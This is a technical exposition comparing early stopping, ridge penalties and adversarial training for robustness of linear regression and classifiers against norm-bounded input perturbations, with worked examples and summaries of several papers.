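Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and its time t stands for the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, solve it exactly for linear regression. With exact labels and a start from zero, the estimate obeys

dθ/dt = Σ̂(θ* − θ),

where Σ̂ is the sample covariance matrix and the training loss is half the mean squared error. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the remaining error decays at rate μ. At time t the estimate has therefore recovered a fraction 1 − exp(−tμ) of that component of θ*. Ridge regression recovers μ/(μ + λ).

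Both methods recover the strongly represented directions first and never recover anything where μ = 0. For small tμ, the fraction recovered is close to tμ, as it is for ridge with a large penalty λ = 1/t. The match is otherwise rough. At λ = 1/t, gradient flow recovers more than ridge wherever μ > 0, by a factor of up to about 1.30. In the two-dimensional example, where the nonzero eigenvalue is 2, gradient flow reaches (0.43, 0.43) at t = 1, while ridge with λ = 1 gives (0.33, 0.33).

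For a given stopping time t, no single λ makes the ridge and early-stopping filters agree at every μ. Ali and colleagues show that the estimate at time t solves a penalized problem with a separate penalty for each direction, μ/(exp(tμ) − 1). At γ = 2, stopping at t = 5 is equivalent to a penalty of 0.13 on the weakest direction and about a trillionth on the strongest, whereas ridge with λ = 1/t applies a penalty of 0.2 to both.

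This hardly affects standard risk. Ali and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance between gradient flow at time t and θ* is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at λ = 1/t, for any inputs and any θ*. The factor of 1.69 comes entirely from label noise. The fraction of θ* that gradient flow is still missing, exp(−tμ), is never larger than ridge's 1/(1 + tμ), so with exact labels gradient flow is at least as close to θ* as the matching ridge estimate. In simulations with 500 samples, 1,000 parameters and noisy labels, the lowest risks of the two methods differed by less than half a percent.

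Donhauser and colleagues rely on this correspondence to conclude from their ridge theorem that early stopping also improves robustness. They leave a formal proof to later work. A proof is needed because the bounds apply to the distance from θ* and do not separately bound the orthogonal component.

### Stopping late, but before convergence

In the regression model with equal input variances, the first-order argument used for shrinking the interpolator supplies the proof. Let cᵢ be the component of θ* along the i-th eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, and let eᵢ = exp(−tμᵢ) be the fraction of it still missing at time t. Write q for the sum of the cᵢ², which is about 1/γ, and D for the sum of the cᵢ²eᵢ. Compared with the interpolator, stopping at t changes the two quantities in the robust risk as follows:

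- The standard risk R rises by Σcᵢ²eᵢ².
- The squared orthogonal component P falls by 2(1 − q)D − Σcᵢ²eᵢ² + D².

Let h be the largest of the eᵢ, which belongs to the most weakly represented direction. The rise in R is at most hD, and the fall in P is at least (2(1 − q) − h)D. As t grows, h tends to zero, so the rise in R becomes negligible compared with the fall in P. For any ε > 0 and γ > 1, stopping late enough, but before convergence, gives a lower robust risk than the exact fit.

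The argument still holds in the proportional limit because the smallest nonzero eigenvalue stays near (√γ − 1)² instead of approaching zero. At γ = 2 and ε = 0.4, these bounds guarantee an improvement for every stopping time above about 12. The same reasoning applies to ordinary gradient descent with small steps, where k steps of size η leave a fraction (1 − ημ)ᵏ missing. The argument requires equal input variances, as the ridge result did.

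### How much early stopping gains

The size of the gain follows from a calculation like the one for ridge. Let L(t) be the average of exp(−tμ) over all d eigenvalues, zeros included. The error's component along θ* tends to L(t) and its squared length to L(2t), so

R = L(2t) and P = L(2t) − L(t)².

The robust risks below are for exact labels and ε = 0.4, with L computed from the Marchenko–Pastur law and the best t chosen. The last column is the lowest robust risk that any vector in the span of the training inputs can reach.

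| γ | Trained to convergence | Best stopping time | Best ridge penalty | Best multiple of the interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.766 | 0.761 | 0.746 | 0.728 |
| 4 | 1.019 | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.944 |
| 8 | 1.090 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

At γ = 2, early stopping achieves only about a quarter of the improvement that ridge does, so we can infer from ridge's benefit that early stopping also helps, but not by how much.

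The reason is that early stopping shrinks directions unevenly, while the ideal vector shrinks every represented direction by the same factor. At γ = 2 the best stopping time is about 4.2, when gradient flow has recovered half of the weakest direction and more than 99.9% of a direction with eigenvalue 2. The best ridge penalty recovers 46% of the weakest direction but only 91% of the eigenvalue-2 direction, so it removes some of the orthogonal component from directions that gradient flow leaves almost unchanged. Stopping early enough to shrink those directions too would nearly eliminate the weak ones and raise the standard risk too much. At t = 2 the robust risk is already slightly above the interpolator's.

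The problem fades with more parameters per sample, because the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ become closer in size. The largest is 34 times the smallest at γ = 2, 9 times at γ = 4 and 4.4 times at γ = 8. The best estimate at γ = 8 also has a very small norm, and early stopping and ridge give nearly the same direction for such estimates. Early in training, the estimate is approximately tΣ̂θ*, which has the direction of a heavily penalized ridge estimate. It improves on predicting zero only if γ is below π/(2ε²), the threshold already found for ridge.

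### Early stopping with unlimited data

Scetbon and Dohmatob prove robustness guarantees for early stopping, but for a different problem. They assume unlimited data and allow inconsistent perturbations, which can change the true target. At time t, gradient flow has reached (I − exp(−tΣ))θ*, where Σ is the true covariance matrix of the inputs, and it converges to θ*. If perturbations were consistent, meaning they left the target unchanged, θ* would have zero robust risk and stopping early could only hurt. Under inconsistent perturbations, the norm of θ* can be too large for robustness, and stopping early gives a solution with a smaller norm.

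If the inputs vary equally in all directions, gradient flow follows the path (1 − exp(−t))θ*, which passes through every multiple of θ* between 0 and 1. For Euclidean attacks, the most robust vector is one of these multiples, so stopping at the right time gives exactly the optimal estimate. At ε = 1 that vector is ½θ*, which gradient flow reaches at t = ln 2, or about 0.69. At ε = 0.4 the optimal vector is θ* itself, so it is best never to stop.

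For inputs with unequal variances, stopping at the best time gives an estimate whose robust risk is at most 1.6862 times the lowest possible. The proof uses an earlier theorem that the most robust vector is θ*, zero, or a ridge-type shrinkage of θ* with some penalty λ. The training path starts at zero and ends at θ*, which covers the first two cases. In the ridge case, stopping at t = 1/λ gives an estimate with standard risk no higher than the ridge vector's and length at most about 1.30 times as great. In the terms of the robust risk that involve the attack, multiplying the length by this factor has the same effect as multiplying the attack size by it, which raises the robust risk by at most the factor's square, 1.6862.

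Shrinking some directions more than others is a handicap in the finite-sample model, but it can be essential when the input variances are unequal. Scetbon and Dohmatob take the power-law input variances of their companion paper, a random θ*, and an attack of size 1/√d. As d grows, the risk of every multiple of θ* stays of constant order, while the best achievable risk tends to zero and early stopping stays within the same factor of it. A robust model gains by dropping the low-variance directions first, because they help the attacker more than they help the predictions. In the finite-sample model, all directions have equal variance and some look weak only by accident of sampling, so there is no such reason to drop them first.

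### Attacks shaped by another norm

The guarantee fails if the attacker can move some inputs much further than others. In the counterexample of Scetbon and Dohmatob, there are two independent inputs of variance 1, and θ* = (1/√m, 1) for a large number m. The attacker may choose any change (δ₁, δ₂) with

δ₁²/m + mδ₂² ≤ ε²,

so it can move the first input by up to ε√m and the second by only ε/√m.

A robust model should ignore the first input, which contributes little to the target and is highly exposed to the attack. The vector (0, 1) ignores it, and both its standard risk and the damage from the attack are proportional to 1/m. But the inputs have equal variance, so gradient flow learns both coordinates at the same rate and stays on the line through θ*. At m = 100 and ε = 1, the estimate at the best stopping time has a robust risk of about 0.91, compared with 0.036 for (0, 1). The ratio of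 these two risks grows without limit as m increases.

Their remedy is to give each feature its own learning rate. Here the rates are 1/m for the exposed input and m for the protected one, which turns the path into

((1 − exp(−t/m))/√m, 1 − exp(−tm)).

At m = 100 and t = 0.05, the second coordinate is 0.99 and the first is still almost zero, so the robust risk is about 0.036. More generally, if the attacker is limited to perturbations δ with δᵀBδ ≤ ε² for a positive definite matrix B, running gradient descent on inputs transformed by B^(1/2) restores the factor of 1.6862.

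The learner must know B to do this. For limits of other shapes, such as a cap on the change to each coordinate, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that suitable learning rates exist when the features are uncorrelated. With those rates, early stopping comes within a factor of about 1.11 of the optimum. Their proof builds the rates from the robust vector that training is meant to find, so a learner can't use it to choose them. They instead propose a two-stage method that estimates θ* and the input covariance, then minimizes an approximation to the robust risk. This method needs a consistent estimate of θ*, which a learner can't get in the noiseless model with more parameters than samples unless θ* has some known structure, such as sparsity.

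### Adversarial training on a fixed training set

With inconsistent Euclidean perturbations, the loss that adversarial training minimizes has a closed form, for the same reason as the robust risk. Writing rᵢ = yᵢ − ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ for the error on the unperturbed example, the training loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖θ‖)² = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + ε²‖θ‖² + (2ε‖θ‖/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ|.

The middle term is a ridge penalty with λ = ε². Donhauser and colleagues conclude that adversarial training prevents interpolation in regression and acts much like ridge, so they analyse estimators trained without perturbations.

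*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) proved that, for small perturbations, the vector that minimizes the adversarial training loss is the minimum-norm interpolator, so it fits every unperturbed label exactly. It does this even though no vector can fit all the perturbed examples, since a loss of zero would require θ = 0, which does not fit nonzero labels.

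The two-dimensional example shows why. For an estimate (c, c) with c between 0 and ½, the loss is the square of

1 − 2c + √2·εc.

When ε is below √2, the loss falls as c increases to the exact fit at c = ½, then rises. The solution is therefore (½, ½) for every ε below √2, and it jumps to zero above that. Ridge with λ = ε² would instead shrink the estimate a little at every positive ε. The difference comes from the last term of the expanded loss. A small step from the exact fit toward zero raises that term by an amount proportional to ε, but lowers the ridge term by only an amount proportional to ε².

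Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the exact threshold. Let X be the matrix of training inputs, y the vector of labels and θ̂₀ the minimum-norm interpolator. Adversarial training returns θ̂₀ if and only if ε is at most

‖θ̂₀‖ / (n·maxᵢ|uᵢ|), where u = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

In their simulations with 60 samples and 200 parameters, the training error of ridge regression fell gradually as the penalty shrank, while that of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the threshold.

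In the noiseless Gaussian model, the length of θ̂₀ is about 1/√γ. The vector u points in a uniformly random direction, so its n entries behave like independent normal variables with standard deviation 1/(n√(γ(γ − 1))). The threshold is therefore about √(γ − 1)/M, where M is the largest absolute value among n standard normal draws. For n = 1,000, M is typically about 3.4, so the threshold is about 0.29 at γ = 2, 0.51 at γ = 4 and 0.78 at γ = 8.

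An attack size of 0.4 is below the last two thresholds. With 1,000 samples and γ above about 2.9, adversarial training against attacks of this size returns the minimum-norm interpolator, so robustness does not improve. With γ fixed, the threshold falls slowly as n grows, like 1/√(2 ln n).

The learner could be trained against larger attacks than those expected at test time. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the best training radius was not always the test radius. They also proved that the solution becomes exactly zero once the training radius ε reaches ‖Xᵀy‖ divided by the sum of the absolute labels. In the Gaussian model, this threshold is about √(π(1 + γ)/2), or 2.8 at γ = 4, so the useful training radii at γ = 4 lie somewhere between 0.5 and 2.8.

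Ribeiro and colleagues view interpolation more favourably. They expect the interpolator to become more robust as the number of features grows, because it solves an adversarial training problem whose radius grows with the number of features in most of their examples. They support this with a bound on the difference between the square roots of the robust and standard risks. For the minimum-norm interpolator, the bound is ε‖θ̂₀‖, which shrinks as γ grows. This limits the damage an attack can add, but it does not compare the interpolator with the shorter vector that has lower robust risk.

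When there are more samples than parameters, adversarial training resembles ridge regression. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the two methods produced very similar coefficients over much of the range of penalties and attack sizes. However, adversarial training set the coefficients exactly to zero when the attacks were large.

Javanmard and colleagues found that, with noisy labels, adversarial training also lowers the *standard* risk when there are more parameters than samples, and raises it when data are plentiful. With exact labels and equal input variances, it cannot lower the standard risk, because the adversarially trained vector lies in the span of the training inputs, and the interpolator has the lowest standard risk of any vector in that span.

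### Training on consistent perturbations

One might hope to avoid the mismatch by training on the same consistent perturbations that the robust risk uses. The training loss becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖θ⊥‖)²,

where θ⊥ is the part of θ perpendicular to θ*. Like testing on consistent perturbations, this requires knowing the direction of θ*. The loss is zero only for a vector that fits the labels and has no orthogonal component, and with exact labels that vector is θ*. In the two-dimensional example the loss for (a, b) is (|1 − a − b| + ε|b|)², and its only minimum is at (1, 0), however small ε is. Donhauser and colleagues leave this kind of training out of their regression analysis for that reason.

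### Adversarial training on a stream of fresh examples

Adversarial training behaves differently when it never reuses an example. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) studies stochastic gradient descent that draws a new input at each step, attacks it, and updates the estimate once. For squared loss and Gaussian inputs, the risk evolves as it would for ordinary least squares with a learning rate and a ridge penalty that both adapt during training, up to constants that do not depend on the dimension. The ratio of the estimate's length to the square root of its standard risk controls both the learning rate and the penalty.

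The formula for the inconsistent robust risk shows where the adaptive penalty comes from. Let k = ‖θ‖/√R. The gradient of that risk equals the gradient of R + λ‖θ‖², multiplied by 1 + √(2/π)·εk, with

λ = (ε² + √(2/π)·ε/k) / (1 + √(2/π)·εk).

The penalty shrinks as the error falls and k grows. Sabelli proves that if the dynamics converge, the limiting estimate solves a ridge problem whose penalty is the limit of the adaptive penalty.

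With equal input variances, exact labels and a very small learning rate, we can find that value by hand. A ridge problem with unlimited data gives θ*/(1 + λ), for which k = 1/λ, and substituting this into the formula yields

λ = ε(ε − √(2/π)) / (1 − √(2/π)·ε).

At ε = 1, the penalty is 1 and the estimate is ½θ*, the same vector that gradient flow reaches when stopped at the best time. At ε = 0.4, the formula gives no positive penalty, and the estimate approaches θ*.

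Reaching the best parameter vector is harder in adversarial training than in ordinary least squares. Without attacks or noise, every example has zero error at θ*, so a small constant learning rate brings the estimate steadily closer. An attacked example still has a positive error at the best vector, so it keeps moving the estimate. Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate guarantees that the estimate steadily approaches the best vector.

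This result is consistent with the threshold of Ribeiro and colleagues, because a stream of fresh examples leaves no fixed set of labels to interpolate. At ε = 0.4, training on the stream tends towards θ*, which has no orthogonal component. Training to convergence on 1,000 stored examples with γ = 4 leads to the minimum-norm interpolator, whose orthogonal component has length 0.43.

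## Classification: the penalty changes the direction of the classifier

Rescaling θ̂ doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions, so a penalty can help only by improving the direction of θ̂. In regression, a penalty helps by shortening the estimate. Donhauser and colleagues found that a penalty improves the classifier's direction when training includes attacks on each coordinate. It then lowers both standard and robust error, whereas in noiseless regression every penalty raises the standard error.

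A very strong penalty is also less of a problem in classification than in regression. The length of the estimate still goes to zero, but its direction converges to a limit that can be a good classifier. Donhauser and colleagues make this point in their *Response to Reviewer U2TN (2)*, after the reviewer questioned why the error stayed low at large λ.

### Robust logistic regression and its limit

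The inputs are again standard normal. The true vector is θ* = (1, 0, …, 0), so the label y is the sign of the first coordinate, either +1 or −1. A consistent perturbation must not change the first coordinate, but the attacker may change each of the others by at most ε (an ℓ∞ limit, common in work on images).

The margin of a training example is y⟨θ, x⟩, which is positive when θ classifies the example correctly. To lower it as far as possible, a consistent attacker moves every coordinate except the first by ε in the harmful direction. The margin then drops by ε‖θ⊥‖₁, where θ⊥ is the orthogonal component and ‖·‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values. What remains is the robust margin,

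mᵢ = yᵢ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖θ⊥‖₁.

For inconsistent perturbations, ‖θ‖₁ replaces ‖θ⊥‖₁. Robust logistic regression minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + λ‖θ‖².

Training data are robustly separable if some vector has a positive robust margin on every example. This always holds when perturbations are consistent and labels are correct, because θ* has no orthogonal component and classifies every example correctly. Inconsistent perturbations can make the data robustly inseparable, although separation is still possible when d is large enough relative to n. On robustly separable data, the unpenalized loss approaches zero as a separating vector grows longer.

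The length of the weight vector has no effect on predictions, but it determines which training examples dominate the loss. Suppose two examples have robust margins of 0.3 and 0.8 under a unit vector. If we scale that vector to length 20, the margins become 6 and 16, and the first example's loss is about 22,000 times the second's. If we scale it to length 0.01 instead, both losses are close to log 2 and fall at nearly the same rate as their margins grow. The direction that minimizes the loss therefore depends mostly on the smallest margin when the vector is long and on the average margin when it is short.

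As λ falls to zero, the estimate grows longer and its direction approaches that of the robust max-margin interpolator, the shortest vector whose robust margins are all at least 1. The unit vector in this direction has the largest minimum robust margin of any unit vector. Gradient descent on the unpenalized loss converges to the same direction, so Donhauser and colleagues treat it as the classifier that training to convergence would produce.

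### The robust error of a linear classifier

Two numbers determine the robust error. One is c = ⟨θ*, θ̂⟩/‖θ̂‖, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the truth. The other is b = ε‖θ̂⊥‖₁/‖θ̂‖, the furthest that a consistent attack can move the score per unit length of θ̂. The formula of Donhauser and colleagues is

robust error = (1/π)·arccos(c) + ½·erf(b/√2) + I(b, c),

where

I(b, c) = ∫₀ᵇ (1/√(2π))·exp(−x²/2)·erf(cx/√(2(1 − c²))) dx.

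The function erf is the error function, and erf(b/√2) is the share of a standard normal distribution within b of zero. The first term of the formula is the standard error. The other two terms add the share of inputs that the classifier gets right by a margin of less than b per unit length. An attacker can push these inputs across the boundary. The integral I appears because a classifier better than chance has more inputs with positive margins than with negative ones.

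As a check, the terms for the 45° vector (½, ½) at ε = 0.4 are 25%, 11.1% and 1.2%, which add up to the 37% found earlier for consistent Euclidean attacks. The two kinds of attack coincide here because the orthogonal component has only one coordinate.

The paper's appendix gives a different integral, with the normal distribution function Φ in place of the inner erf. The version with erf is correct. If c = 0 and the attack is unlimited, it gives a robust error of 1, while the version with Φ gives 1.25. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) derives an integral for unrestricted attacks that agrees with the erf version.

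In higher dimensions, robustness to these attacks depends on how sparse the orthogonal component is as well as on how long it is. An orthogonal component of length 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 1 if it lies on one coordinate, and about 89 if it spreads evenly over 7,999 coordinates. The two vectors make the same angle with θ* and have the same standard error, but the attacker can move the second one's score about 89 times as far.

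### The limit theorem

The main classification theorem of Donhauser and colleagues gives the limits of both errors as d and n grow with d/n tending to γ. It assumes the sparse truth and an attack size ε = ε₀/√d, with ε₀ constant. If ε itself were constant, the effect of an attack on a dense vector would grow without limit, because the vector's ℓ1 norm is of order √d times its ℓ2 norm. The theorem covers penalized estimates with a fixed λ > 0 and, by a separate argument, the robust max-margin interpolator.

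Unlike the ridge theorem, it has no closed form. The limits depend on three numbers:

- ν∥ is the limit of the alignment ⟨θ̂, θ*⟩.
- ν⊥ is the limit of the length of the orthogonal component.
- δ is the limit of ‖θ̂⊥‖₁/√d.

The error formula applies with c = ν∥/ν and b = ε₀δ/ν, where ν = √(ν∥² + ν⊥²). The three numbers are part of the solution to a scalar optimization problem, which has a few single numbers as unknowns instead of a vector of d parameters. The problem has six unknowns for a penalized estimate and seven for the interpolator.

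To reach that problem, Donhauser and colleagues use the Convex Gaussian Minimax Theorem, a tool for optimization problems that contain a large Gaussian matrix. They first rewrite training as a minimization over θ and a maximization over a vector u with one entry per training example. The random inputs then enter only through a product uᵀXθ, where X is the matrix of inputs. The theorem lets them study a simpler problem, with

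‖u‖·⟨g, θ⟩ + ‖θ‖·⟨h, u⟩

in place of that product. Here g and h are independent vectors of d and n standard normal draws. At n = 1,000 and d = 8,000, this replaces eight million random numbers with nine thousand. The two problems have the same limiting solution provided that the remaining terms are convex in θ and concave in u and that both vectors can stay within bounded sets.

The labels depend on the first coordinate of each input, so the proof makes the replacement only for the other coordinates, which are independent of the labels. The problem then depends on u only through its length, and on θ⊥ only through its length, its ℓ1 norm and its inner product with g. The best θ⊥ comes from soft thresholding g, which moves each entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets entries smaller than that in absolute value to exactly zero. As d and n grow, the remaining sums over coordinates and examples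 converge to averages over normal variables.

Consistent and inconsistent training perturbations lead to the same limits because their losses differ only by ε times the absolute value of the first coordinate of θ, a term that vanishes as ε shrinks at the rate 1/√d. The theorem also extends to flipped training labels. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) derives exact limits of the same kind for a broad class of convex losses.

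Donhauser and colleagues solve the scalar problem numerically at ε = 0.05 and plot the errors for λ = 1 and for the interpolator. The penalized classifier has the lower robust error, and simulations with n = 1,000 follow the predicted curves. The calculation becomes unstable at small γ. The evidence for a benefit is exact at the plotted values, but the theorem does not establish that a positive λ is better for every γ and ε, as an inequality does for ridge regression. A companion workshop paper, *Maximizing the Robust Margin Provably Overfits on Noiseless Data* (Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues, 2021), presents this result as proof that driving the adversarial training loss to zero is suboptimal on noiseless data.

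### Experiments with ridge and early stopping

The main experiment uses n = 1,000, d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, with inconsistent perturbations in training and consistent ones at test time. Donhauser and colleagues used a convex solver to fit the classifier at a range of penalties, and solved the margin problem directly for the interpolator.

As λ fell, the smallest robust margin rose from negative to positive, at which point the classifier fitted every perturbed training example. Lowering λ well past that point substantially raised both the standard and the robust error. Donhauser, Tifrea and colleagues note in the poster for their workshop paper, *Maximizing the robust margin provably overfits on noiseless data*, that ridge avoids the max-margin solution by giving a negative robust margin.

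Early stopping had a similar effect in an experiment that used 500,000 steps of gradient descent from zero on the unpenalized loss. The step size started at 0.01 and doubled every 30,000 steps until step 300,000. Stopping partway gave much lower standard and robust errors than training to the end. There is no formal proof of this, but early in training, while θ is short, every example has nearly the same influence on the gradient, so gradient descent improves the average margin just as a strongly penalized fit does.

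The best stopping time may differ for standard and robust error. Peng and Yang report that, in their numerical results for regression, robustness may require stopping much earlier than the point where standard risk is lowest.

The overfitting also occurs without mislabelled perturbations. The inconsistent perturbations in the earlier experiments move about 8% of inputs across the true boundary at ε = 0.1, so they could have acted as label noise. To test this, Donhauser and colleagues trained with consistent perturbations, which leave every label correct. The robust errors were close to the earlier ones over a range of d/n, and the interpolator was again worse than the best penalized classifier.

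### Average margin against smallest margin

The theorem's equations do not explain why the penalty helps. Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that it gives a sparser vector, with a smaller ratio of ℓ1 norm to ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm, and they support this with simulations.

Their argument compares strong and weak penalties. A strong penalty keeps θ short, so the loss is nearly linear in the margins, and training maximizes the average robust margin,

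(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖θ⊥‖₁.

With a large penalty, training only has to balance sparsity against the average robust margin. As the penalty vanishes, training instead maximizes the smallest robust margin, so it must adjust the weights to raise the margin of every example near the true boundary. In high dimensions the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, so an adjustment that helps one example does little for the others. The classifier therefore needs many separate adjustments, which spread its weight over many coordinates.

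Let h now be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training examples. In the limit of large λ, the estimate is proportional to h after soft thresholding at ε, with the first entry unchanged. The first entry of h is about √(2/π), or 0.80. The other entries are noise with standard deviation 1/√n, about 0.032. At ε = 0.1 the threshold is more than three standard deviations, so only about 13 of the 7,999 irrelevant coordinates remain nonzero.

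The table compares this limit with the true vector and the robust max-margin interpolator at n = 1,000, d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, for consistent perturbations. The interpolator's values come from solving the limiting problem numerically. Margins are per unit length.

| | True vector | Very strong penalty | Robust max-margin interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero coordinates | 1 | about 14 | about 530 |
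| Ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 norm | 1 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Smallest robust margin | about 0.001 | below 0 | 0.26 |
| Average robust margin | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Standard error | 0% | 1.7% | 7% |
| Robust error | 0% | 2.3% | 30% |

The true vector θ* has a high average margin but a tiny smallest margin, because a few of the 1,000 training inputs always lie close to the true boundary. A vector with a large smallest margin therefore cannot be close to θ*. Almost half of the training examples lie at exactly the interpolator's smallest margin, 0.26, which it achieves by putting weight on more than 500 irrelevant coordinates. The strongly penalized classifier misclassifies some training examples but points almost exactly along θ*.

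Simulations by Donhauser and colleagues show the same pattern between these extremes. As λ fell, the smallest robust margin rose, the average robust margin fell, and the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm closely tracked the rising robust error. This is good evidence for the mechanism in this model, but it is a correlation along one path of estimates, and nobody has proved that sparsity explains the whole difference at every λ.

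*Tight bounds for maximum ℓ₁-margin classifiers* (Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang, 2022) later proved part of this argument for a related classifier, the one that maximizes the smallest margin relative to its ℓ1 norm. It is trained without adversarial perturbations, on noiseless labels generated by a sparse ground truth. Its error falls only as n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, which is the rate already known for ground truths that are not sparse. Sparsity therefore does not improve the rate, even though the ℓ1 norm favours sparse vectors. Methods that maximize the average margin under an ℓ1 constraint achieve n^(−1/2), up to similar factors. Halving the error takes about eight times as many samples at the first rate and about four times as many at the second.

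Stojanovic and colleagues give the same intuition as the earlier paper. The true vector has a small margin, and the trained classifier reaches a much larger one by overfitting the examples near the boundary. Their classifier involves neither attacks nor a ridge penalty, so the theorem supports the reasoning about smallest margins but does not prove the conjecture.

The explanation relies on training inputs near the true boundary, but some datasets have few. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (2021) analyses two clusters, one for each class, with noisy labels. If the distance between the clusters grows fast enough with d and the attack is small enough relative to that distance, unpenalized adversarial training reaches a robust error close to the rate of label noise. Maximizing the smallest margin is then nearly harmless, even though the classifier overfits.

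Donhauser and colleagues chose a sparse ground truth to suit training against per-coordinate attacks, which already favours sparse vectors. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) gives a theoretical account of this preference when samples are plentiful. If the ground truth were dense, sparsity would no longer indicate a good direction, and the proposed explanation would not hold as it stands.

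### Flipped labels and large perturbations

If the robust max-margin solution is the problem, anything that stops training from reaching it might help, including wrong labels. Donhauser and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the training labels. They again used n = 1,000, d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, and averaged the results over five random datasets. Training used consistent perturbations, so the flips were the only source of noise.

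When few labels were flipped, the data stayed robustly separable and the unpenalized training loss still went to zero. Once enough labels were flipped, no vector could separate the perturbed examples, and the loss had a minimum at a vector of finite length, much as it does with a penalty. With moderate flipping, the unpenalized classifier had a lower robust error than the interpolator trained on clean labels.

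The best ridge penalty always did better still, and Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend adding label noise. The formula for very strong penalties shows why wrong labels do so little harm to a penalized classifier. Flipping 10% of the labels lowers the first entry of h from 0.80 to 0.64 and leaves the size of the noise in the other entries unchanged. At the same settings, the standard error rises only from 1.7% to about 2.1%.

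Large inconsistent perturbations can have a similar effect. In experiments with d = 500 and n = 200 or 1,000, unpenalized classifiers trained on consistent and inconsistent perturbations had nearly equal robust errors when ε was small, but inconsistent training gave the lower robust error when ε was large. For n = 1,000, Donhauser and colleagues traced the difference to the training loss, which no longer vanished under large inconsistent perturbations. The perturbations made some examples impossible to fit, which kept the classifier away from the max-margin solution.

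Comparing an unpenalized method with a noisier version of it can therefore be misleading. The noise may appear to improve robustness in its own right when it only prevents an exact fit, which a tuned penalty does better.

### Euclidean attacks and training without attacks

The benefit of the ridge penalty almost disappears when training uses Euclidean perturbations. Donhauser and colleagues trained with inconsistent Euclidean perturbations of size 0.5 and tested with consistent ones, at n = 1,000 and a range of d/n. Robust errors were large, and even the best penalty hardly reduced them.

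Such an attack lowers every margin by ε‖θ‖, which depends only on the length of θ, so the vector that maximizes the smallest margin at a given length is the same with or without the attack. With a very strong penalty, the estimate points in the direction of h, as it does in ordinary training. At γ = 8, these two extremes have cosines of about 0.275 and 0.272 with θ*. Both have a standard error of 41% and a robust error of 61%, so a penalty that moves the estimate between them can barely reduce either error.

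Donhauser and colleagues also trained without an attack and tested with consistent per-coordinate perturbations of size 0.1. Neither the standard nor the robust error showed overfitting, but both were much higher than after adversarial training. The comparison is uninformative for the robust error, which had already reached its maximum once d exceeded n.

This setting is far beyond the maximum. Training without attacks does not favor sparsity, so the orthogonal component spreads over all the coordinates. At d = 8,000, the attacker can move the score by about 6.9 per unit length of θ̂, while almost every test input lies within 3 of the boundary. The attack therefore succeeds on almost every input whatever the penalty, so a flat robust error here does not mean that the interpolator is as good as a penalized classifier.

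### Penalties that suit the attack

Ridge promotes sparsity only indirectly, so an ℓ1 penalty is an obvious alternative. In a reply to a reviewer, Donhauser and colleagues report that switching to one brought the robust error close to zero in their experiments with a sparse ground truth. They kept ridge because its limit as the penalty goes to zero is the interpolator that gradient descent reaches.

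Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) compare penalties more systematically, for inconsistent attacks and a truth with independent random coordinates. They train adversarially, tune λ separately for each penalty and compute the limiting errors. Against per-coordinate attacks of size 0.2, the ℓ1 penalty gives a lower robust error than ridge when samples are scarce relative to parameters. The advantage comes from the boundary error, the share of inputs misclassified only under attack. As samples become very scarce, this error goes to zero under the ℓ1 penalty but not under the other penalties they tried.

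With as many samples as parameters, the best penalty of the form Σⱼ|θⱼ|^r depends on the attack size ε. The value of r that gives the lowest robust error is close to 2 (ridge) for small attacks and falls smoothly towards 1 (the ℓ1 penalty) as ε grows. At intermediate attack sizes, it lies strictly between the two.

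## Whether interpolation itself is to blame

With exact labels, θ* fits the training data perfectly, so it is also an interpolator, and its robust risk is zero. In classification, θ* classifies every consistently perturbed training point correctly and has no robust error. The results on the minimum-norm and robust max-margin interpolators therefore show that these two rules for choosing among exact fits give poor solutions, not that an exact fit is harmful in itself.

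A slightly better choice of interpolator would lower the robust risk more than the best ridge penalty does. Every vector on the line from the minimum-norm interpolator to θ* fits the labels exactly. Moving a fraction s of the way along this line multiplies the estimation error by 1 − s, and so multiplies the robust risk by (1 − s)² at every ε. At γ = 2 and ε = 0.4, moving 2% of the way lowers the robust risk from 0.766 to 0.735, while the best ridge penalty lowers it only to 0.746. But the line points along the part of θ* that the training data do not determine, so a learner needs other information to follow it.

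### Exact recovery of a sparse vector

Sparsity is one example of such information. If we expect most entries of θ* to be zero, we can choose the interpolator with the smallest ℓ1 norm instead of the smallest Euclidean norm. Take θ* = (1, 0) again, but let the training input be (2, 1), with label 2. The interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.8, 0.4), while the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is θ*. With a single example in two dimensions, minimizing the ℓ1 norm recovers θ* only if the input's first coordinate is larger in absolute value than its second. For the input (1, 2), with label 1, it gives (0, ½) instead.

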